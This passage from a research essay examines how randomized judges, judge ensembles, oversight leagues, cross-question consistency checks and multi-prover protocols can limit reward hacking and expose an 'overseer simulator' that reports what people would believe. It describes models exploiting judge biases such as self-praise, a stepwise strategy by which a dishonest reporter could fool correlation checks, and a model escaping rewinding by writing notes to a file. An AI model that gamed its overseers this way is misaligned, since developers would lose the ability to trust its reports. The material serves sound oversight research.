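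Noisy rewards slow learning, so a shortcut that exploits one heavily weighted criterion should spread more slowly than a general improvement. Yang and colleagues present this as motivation and do not claim to have established the mechanism. The protection would also wear off as the noise averages out. Over 100 steps, the standard deviation of the first answer's average lead falls to 0.25, a tenth of the expected lead. And a template that met ten lightly weighted criteria at once would get rewards as steady as a better answer's.

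Dividing by the standard deviation may matter more than the noise. The formulas describe the lead before this division, and the standard deviation depends on which criteria remain. For example, a rubric might have one criterion worth 10 points and another worth 1, and a group of four answers might include one that meets both, one that meets only the 10-point criterion, one that meets only the 1-point criterion, and one that meets neither.

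| Criteria met | Advantage, full rubric | Average advantage, one criterion at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.1 | 1 |
| Heavy only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Light only | −0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | −1.1 | −1 |

When only one criterion counts, the division makes every advantage 1 or −1 regardless of that criterion's weight, so the heavy criterion loses its extra influence. In this example, dropout changes the average direction of training as well as adding noise.

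One of Yang and colleagues' comparisons fits this explanation. They tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish the answers in a group. Its late medical score was 27.0, the lowest of any run at that size, and the proxy judge overcredited it the most. Concentrating rewards on a few criteria seems to have made them easier to exploit, though this result also comes from a single run.

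A similar shift could occur if each group of answers is scored by one overseer drawn at random from a pool. After the division, an overseer who scores every answer between 6 and 7 has as much influence as one who uses the whole scale from 1 to 10. This can change which answers training favors, but only when the overseers disagree.

### Criteria that repeat one another

Dropping criteria individually works poorly when several of them reward the same thing. One medical rubric concerned nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in young children. Three of its 16 criteria rewarded the model for explaining that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If the program discards eight criteria at random, it removes all three only 10% of the time, so at least one usually remains to reward that explanation.

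Yang and colleagues' solution, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a unit. With 50% dropout, the three criteria then disappear together about half the time. The average lead before standardization stays the same, but the reward for meeting all three becomes much less dependable.

Block Dropout produced higher gold scores than individual dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from only the later runs of the one combination that Yang and colleagues ran twice. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower than individual dropout, so the average gain across both sets of runs is less than one point.

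In a sample of science answers, discarding half of the criteria individually removed only about 20% of the variation in reward, because the remaining criteria mostly favored the same answers. Yang and colleagues estimated that discarding half in groups would remove about 30%.

A random draw would be less effective if many of the overseers resembled one another. Suppose eight of the twelve overseers in a pool come from one family and share a blind spot. A draw from all twelve picks one of those eight two thirds of the time, so a false answer that exploits the blind spot earns more approval on average than the truth. If the developer first draws a family and then an overseer from it, and the other four overseers each count as their own family, the draw picks an overseer with the blind spot only one time in five, and the truth earns more approval on average.

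Unlike Block Dropout, drawing overseers by family changes the average reward. This method works only if the developer knows which overseers make the same mistakes. Company names are a poor guide to that, because AI judges from different companies share many errors.

### Averaging several judges

A developer can average every judge's score for each answer, which gives the same expected reward as drawing one judge at random but without the noise from the draw. Researchers studied averaging with reward models before rubrics became common. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five small reward models on the same data, each from a different random starting point. A larger reward model provided the labels and served as the gold-standard judge.

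They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. With the mean, one mistaken score can put a bad answer ahead of a better one. Suppose four models give a bad answer 2 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 12, while all five give a decent answer 3. The bad answer has the higher mean, 4 to 3, but the decent answer wins by 3 to 2 on the lowest score, and by 3 to −4 when half the variance is subtracted from the mean. Using one randomly drawn score has the same weakness as the mean, because the bad answer would earn 4 points on average.

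Coste and colleagues then used each rule to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, averaging eventually picked answers that the gold judge scored lower, but the other two rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline, but preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Later work found less benefit. As Afrin and Shihab recount, Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that combining reward models worked better when the models already differed before learning to judge, but that all of them still missed some of the same failures. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeatedly retrained reward models during training and found that the various ways of combining them performed similarly. With small reward models, the most reliable approach was to train a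 single one on all the preference data collected so far.

Methods that penalize disagreement can also be misleading, because judges who tend to make the same errors disagree less and so look more trustworthy. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from their scores alone, because the same scores would result if the answers really were that good. Suppose five judges have errors with a variance of 1. If the correlation between their errors is 0.1, the variance of their average error is 0.28 and the expected disagreement among them is 0.72. If the correlation is 0.8, the average is much less reliable, with a variance of 0.84, but the expected disagreement falls to 0.16.

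Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested averaging the ratings of language models used as judges. They trained a small model to answer medical questions, using the same rubrics each time. The model scored 0.338 on a test when trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as its only judge, and 0.296 when trained with only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Training on the average of the two judges' ratings produced a score of 0.307, closer to the result for the worse judge.

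Liu and colleagues then stopped the model from learning from answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed, about 5% of the total. Its score rose to 0.347. But the results depended on how much disagreement the method allowed. On a smaller test, one of the four cutoffs beat plain averaging and the other three did worse.

When only one grader in twelve notices a problem with an answer, picking a grader at random usually rewards the bad answer. Ignoring answers that graders disagree on avoids this, but it also discards the one correct verdict. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded answers might include some where only one grader noticed a safety problem.

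Neither approach helps with doubts that all the judges share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that the judge errors a model carried over to new questions were systematic rejections of correct answers. When judges shared a doubt, the trained model learned to refuse, even when a jury of judges graded it.

### Drawing a different judge each time

Experiments that draw a different judge model at random during reinforcement learning are hard to find. The closest practical example may be a feature of *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents. The feature keeps the same judge but picks the judge's instructions at random for each call, so that a model can't adapt to one fixed prompt. The toolkit's documentation recommends this judge mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every answer would slow training.

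Even a single judge is slightly random. *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges for agents that operate computers, ran the same judge twice on the same cases and found that 6% to 9% of its verdicts changed. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone, even though at least one judge in the pool was right in 99% of cases. Neither a vote nor a random draw can reliably pick out the correct verdict.

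Varying the instructions could still be worthwhile. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared groups of judges that rated text for sentiment and toxicity. Groups whose judges could also differ in prompt and rating scale were less biased than groups whose judges differed only in model. Adding a second judge helped the most, and each further judge helped less. No model was training against these judges, so the study can't show whether the benefit would last under repeated attempts to exploit them.

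Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment that could be adapted to test randomly drawn graders properly. They gave a judge known biases by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a particular feature. They tracked the score without the bonus separately, so they could see when a model began to exploit the bias.

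On instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a judge's preference for certain words at step 116, for a certain format at step 301, and for self-praise at step 478. It never exploited a bonus for phrases that bless the user. Features that often appeared in successful answers early in training spread fastest. On health questions, a small model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a judge biased toward self-praise.

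To study overseer pools, researchers could plant the same bias in one of twelve judges, in half of them or in all of them, and draw one judge at random for each group of answers. With one biased judge, the average bonus would be 0.04, so a feature that made answers even slightly worse should no longer be worth using. With twelve, the bonus would be 0.5 whichever judge was drawn. If exploitation still started much later with the random draw than without it, randomness would offer some protection beyond its effect on the average reward.

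### Evaluators that keep changing

A model trained against a fixed pool of graders has time to learn what they have in common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that repeated optimization against the same panel can expose blind spots that its members share. An oversight league, proposed in 2022, is meant to prevent this by training the evaluator alongside the model. The model looks for answers that fool the evaluator, and the evaluator learns to recognize them.

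An oversight league is modeled on AlphaStar, an AI system that learned to play the video game StarCraft II by competing against a league of other players. The model faces past evaluators as well as the current one, so that it doesn't forget old weaknesses, and the evaluator faces past versions of the model for the same reason. The evaluator also gets extra training to keep it ahead. For example, it might practice on inputs altered to cause the largest possible errors, or learn to reject artificial examples designed to earn its highest scores.

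In a league, the average judgment changes over time, which doesn't happen with random draws from a fixed pool. If a model learns to exploit one evaluator's mistake, the next evaluator may no longer make it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports that having two AI systems argue before a judge can reduce gaming, which offers some support for using an opponent in training. A debate opponent exposes mistakes in an answer, though, rather than changing the evaluator as a league does.

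A league can make an evaluator harder to fool without making its standard the right one. The evaluator starts with good examples chosen by people and treats the model's outputs as examples to reject. Many standards may fit those examples, and the competition doesn't favor the one people intended. For instance, an evaluator could become excellent at detecting whether people would press a "like" button without learning what is good for them.

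Supporters can reply that the model keeps producing subtler bad examples, which narrow down the possible standards. Image generators trained in a similar contest show that this can work to some extent. They learned to produce far more realistic pictures, though visible flaws often remained. But those generators had real photographs to imitate.

In the vault scenario, people can supply good examples only for the easy cases, where an honest reporter and an overseer simulator give the same answers. The league could therefore settle on an evaluator that checks answers against what a person watching the camera would believe. Further competition would make that evaluator better at applying the wrong standard.

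## Are hidden questions harder to game than hidden judges?

When developers hide the judge, a simulator can still choose each answer separately, because the expected reward for an answer depends only on the pool's average verdict on it. Developers could instead hide which other answers they will compare each answer with. Christiano and colleagues describe this strategy as penalizing inconsistencies across inputs, and it offers the best argument that secrecy can make simulation computationally demanding.

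An ordinary overseer simulator gives the most convincing answer to each question without making its answers consistent with each other. If training compares its answers on many randomly chosen inputs, the simulator has to make each answer consistent with those it would give on inputs it hasn't seen, and the number of possible inputs is enormous. An honest reporter doesn't have to do this, because true answers are already consistent. If developers also penalize computation, honest reporting might become the way to pass with the smallest penalty.

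### Two nearly identical thefts

*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of proposals from a 2022 contest, gives the example of a robber who puts a screen in front of the vault's camera, plays a movie of the diamond on it, and then steals the diamond. The robber tries this ten times, raising the screen faster each time. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine attempts. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video looks normal.

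| | Ninth theft | Tenth theft |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Screen goes up | Nothing unusual |
| Honest reporter | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Overseer simulator | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

Someone who watches only the tenth video will approve of the answer "safe", but someone who compares the two cases will see that almost identical actions led to opposite answers, and may suspect a simulator.

The comparison works best if the reporter doesn't know about it. A reporter that knows someone will compare the ninth and tenth thefts can say "stolen" for both, and still say "safe" when someone asks about the tenth alone. If it answers each question in a separate run, without knowing the other question, it has to settle on one answer to the tenth. If the developer picks one of the nine neighboring pairs at random for each comparison, a reporter that says "safe" fails one comparison in nine on average, and has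 a 97% chance of being caught at least once in 30 comparisons.

This changes the reward formula. Let *f*(*x*) be the reporter's answer to question *x*, and let *P*(*x*′) be the probability that the developer compares it with the answer to question *x*′. If *c* is the penalty when two answers don't fit together, the expected reward is

*R*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) − Σ *P*(*x*′) · *c*(*x*, *f*(*x*); *x*′, *f*(*x*′))

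The first term is the pool's average approval, which a mixture simulator can maximize by handling each question separately. The second term depends on the reporter's answers to all the other questions. With 1,000 questions, there are 499,500 pairs of answers to keep consistent.

Comparisons can also penalize honest answers, because a small change sometimes has a large effect. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a ball: slightly changing its momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later. Measuring similarity by the predictor's internal activations doesn't solve this. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" changes its activations only slightly but greatly changes what they mean.

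### Correlations that give a simulator away

People can also look for suspicious patterns across many answers. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will steal a diamond unless the vault stops them. The vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe.

Some plans include a step, *X*, that repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory. People can see this step but don't know that it can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor correctly estimates a 49% chance of tampering for plans that include *X*, while people still think the chance is 1%.

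In 1,000 runs that include *X*, an honest reporter would report tampering in about 490, a successful defense in about 10, and both in about 5, as expected if the two events were independent.

The simulator starts from the roughly 500 videos in which the diamond looks safe. A person would consider tampering and a successful defense equally likely explanations for each video, and either one is enough without the other. The simulator therefore reports about 250 cases of each, but only two or three in which both happened. If the two were independent, there would be about 62. People could penalize this pattern without understanding what *X* does.

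### Why two provers are better than one

Complexity theory has a precise version of this idea, called an interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier chooses its questions partly by tossing coins. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover should have much chance of convincing it of a false one.

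Hiding the coin tosses from a single prover adds almost nothing to what a verifier can check. Goldwasser and Sipser proved this in 1986, and *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (Goldreich and Leshkowitz, 2016) explains the result. A verifier that reveals each toss immediately can check everything that a verifier with secret tosses can, using at most two more rounds of questions. The tosses must still be random so that the prover can't predict the next question. A verifier without randomness can check only claims that have a short written proof.

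With one prover, a verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation took. This class of problems is called PSPACE. With two provers who can't see each other's questions, the verifier can check claims in NEXP, a class that includes claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long. This holds even if the provers agree on a strategy beforehand. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved the two-prover result in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*.

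Separating the provers helps because a single prover remembers earlier questions and can adapt its later answers to them. The verifier can prevent this by asking the first prover all its questions, then asking the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know the other questions, so it can't adapt its answer to them.

If the claim is false, hardly any fixed set of answers will satisfy the verifier. The first prover therefore has to give at least one answer that differs from the second prover's. With 20 questions, the verifier has at least a 5% chance of repeating the one that exposes the difference. After 100 rounds, the provers' chance of escaping detection is at most about 0.6%.

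Christiano and colleagues compare consistency checks to a verifier questioning two separated provers. To lie successfully, the provers need a false story that stays consistent whatever the verifier asks each of them, and finding one can be too hard even with exponential time.

### Using one model as two provers

A developer can get two separate provers by running the same model twice. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that saves a model's state, asks a question, then restores that state and asks another question, which the model answers with no memory of the first.

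A verifier with one rewindable prover can provably check the same claims as a verifier with several separated provers, but rewinding can be much more efficient. Suppose a false claim passes a 100-question rewinding protocol at most a third of the time. When Guan and colleagues convert such a protocol to two provers, they can guarantee only that the false claim passes at most 99.3% of the time, because the second prover checks just one of the 100 answers. The verifier needs many more repetitions to be equally confident.

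Multi-prover verification usually relies on the assumption that the provers are separate. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) uses multiple provers to certify that logical formulas have no solution. On formulas with up to 250 variables, its verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker, although the provers took about 150 times as long as an ordinary solver. The paper notes that the verifier can't confirm that two provers are independent or that a prover has no memory.

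Developers have more control over their own models. But Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the model can save information anywhere the developer doesn't also restore. An AI agent could do this by writing notes to a file. Training can also teach separate copies a shared strategy, which the theory allows as long as neither copy learns the other's questions.

### When the standard is human judgment

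The theorems about one and two provers apply to claims with exact mathematical definitions. Their proofs convert a claim into polynomials and test those polynomials at points that don't correspond to ordinary questions. A developer can't convert and test a guard's judgment about whether the diamond looks safe in this way.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies claims that depend on a source the verifier can question but can't analyze, such as human judgment. Not all such claims can have efficient proofs. For example, if a conclusion depends on every one of 10,000 judgments being correct, the verifier has to check them all.

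Verification becomes possible if the conclusion would hold even when a small share of the judgments are wrong. Suppose a model reviews a contract and reports what an expert would think of each passage. If it could reach a false conclusion only by misreporting more than 5% of those judgments, checking 60 at random would expose at least one misreport about 95% of the time. The number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

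Guan and colleagues tested a protocol based on this idea with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels at a time and was 59.4% accurate. The claim to be verified was that most of its verdicts on different sets of pixels favored a particular digit. The verifier needed a median of only 74 to 80 verdicts, even as the total number grew from 256 to about 67 million. The mathematical guarantee limited a cheating prover's chance of success to less than one in a trillion.

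The experiment used only honest provers, and the researchers selected 50 images on which the majority was fairly secure. They also note that the verifier could have estimated the majority just as easily by sampling verdicts, without any prover. The protocol is meant for calculations that involve more than counting verdicts.

These protocols also treat the judge's answers as the truth, so they let a model prove what people would say about the footage, but not whether the diamond is there.

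Informal questioning lacks even these guarantees. *Debate update* reports that in debates between people, a dishonest debater can often build a flawed argument that seems hard to distinguish from an honest one. Developers who question a model in ordinary language may face the same problem.

### A simulator that plays to look consistent

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a simulator can always find some false story that passes the checks. If consistency alone could rule out every false story, people could use it to discover the truth without any other evidence. In practice, people also rely on assumptions, such as expecting that simple explanations which worked before will probably work again.

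They describe how a simulator might defeat the check for suspicious correlations:

1. It works out what a person would conclude from the video.
2. It looks for steps like *X* that would create a suspicious correlation in those conclusions.
3. It changes its answers to push the correlation the other way, without contradicting the video.
4. It repeats this until the answers look consistent enough.

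Most of this work depends on how people think, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. But the simulator also needs to know which way people are wrong about the effects of *X*. To find out, it might have to run the predictor many times, which could take more computation than answering honestly.

The simulator could avoid this computation by using a third model that is only slightly better than a person. In Christiano and colleagues' example, the human model has size *N*, the third model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹²*N*. If compute is proportional to size, running the third model a million times would take 1/500,000 of the compute needed to run the predictor once.

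The simulator might look more consistent than an honest reporter, because it can add correlations opposite to those people find suspicious. People's beliefs also contain systematic errors, so a check based on those beliefs could penalize true answers. Still, Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might give honest reporting a large computational advantage.

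A participant in the 2022 discussion of the prize challenged the idea of a third model. If that model understood the memory trick but not a much more sophisticated hack, the participant argued, it could help the simulator pass checks on the trick but not on the hack. A large enough penalty for inconsistency should then still favor honesty. The participant also asked why a model only twice the size of a person's would correct most of the differences between that person and a predictor a trillion times larger.

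A defender of the counterexample replied that the predictor might not predict much better than the third model. The largest correlations should appear where people are most wrong, and the third model would probably detect those errors too. Even a rough estimate of the errors' size could remove most of the suspicious pattern. The simulator would do slightly worse on consistency but could make up for it by being faster and simpler.

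Both sides agreed the check might work better if honest reporting always received the lowest possible penalty. The defender suspected someone could extend the counterexample to that case, but wasn't sure. Developers could make the third model less useful by focusing checks on plans that only the predictor understands, provided people can recognize which plans to compare.

### Choosing one plausible story

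Some contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because only an honest reporter would distinguish a stolen diamond from a safe one when the videos are identical.

The Alignment Research Center found that a simulator could vary its answers without being honest. It could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose a world that a person would consider possible given the video. If a person would put the chance of theft at 10%, the simulator would answer "stolen" about one time in ten, whether or not a theft had happened.

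This could also defeat cross-questioning. If two separate runs start from the same predictor state, they can choose the same imaginary world and give matching answers about it without communicating. The developer would then need questions whose answers rule out that world, because agreement between the runs would not be enough.

Other contestants proposed consistency constraints to stop reporters from inventing separate answers to questions that people can't settle. The Alignment Research Center thought these constraints could make inventing answers much harder. But a video always leaves some questions unanswered, possibly including whether anyone tampered with the camera.

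### Training models to answer consistently

In 2025, Irpan and colleagues tested a simpler kind of consistency by training a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to answer questions under pressure the same way it answered plain versions of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the model's score for avoiding flattery rose from 48.9 to about 62, with almost no change on a general knowledge test. Training on older answers that the model hadn't written damaged its abilities.

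The same paper describes a proposal to extend this method to honesty. The developer first finds facts that the model knows, by checking that its answers agree across neutral wordings and match a source text. The developer then asks the model plain questions about these facts, with an instruction to be honest, and trains it to give the same answers under pressure without the instruction. In an earlier experiment, similar instructions improved honesty under pressure by 9 to 12 percentage points.

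This kind of training could stop a model from changing its answer when a prompt reveals what the overseer wants to hear. It wouldn't expose a mixture simulator, which doesn't need such hints.

In *Self-CTRL* (2026), a model states a general rule about its own behavior and separately responds to a specific request. Training rewards the model when the rule correctly predicts the response. If the rule implies that the model should refuse a request but the model complies, training can fix the mismatch by teaching it either to refuse or to relax the rule.

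The two thefts present the same choice, since a reporter could be consistent by saying "safe" both times. Training rules this out only because people can see the ninth theft and label it correctly. A comparison can then extend that label to the tenth. If a theft relies on physics nobody understands, there may be no similar case that people can label.
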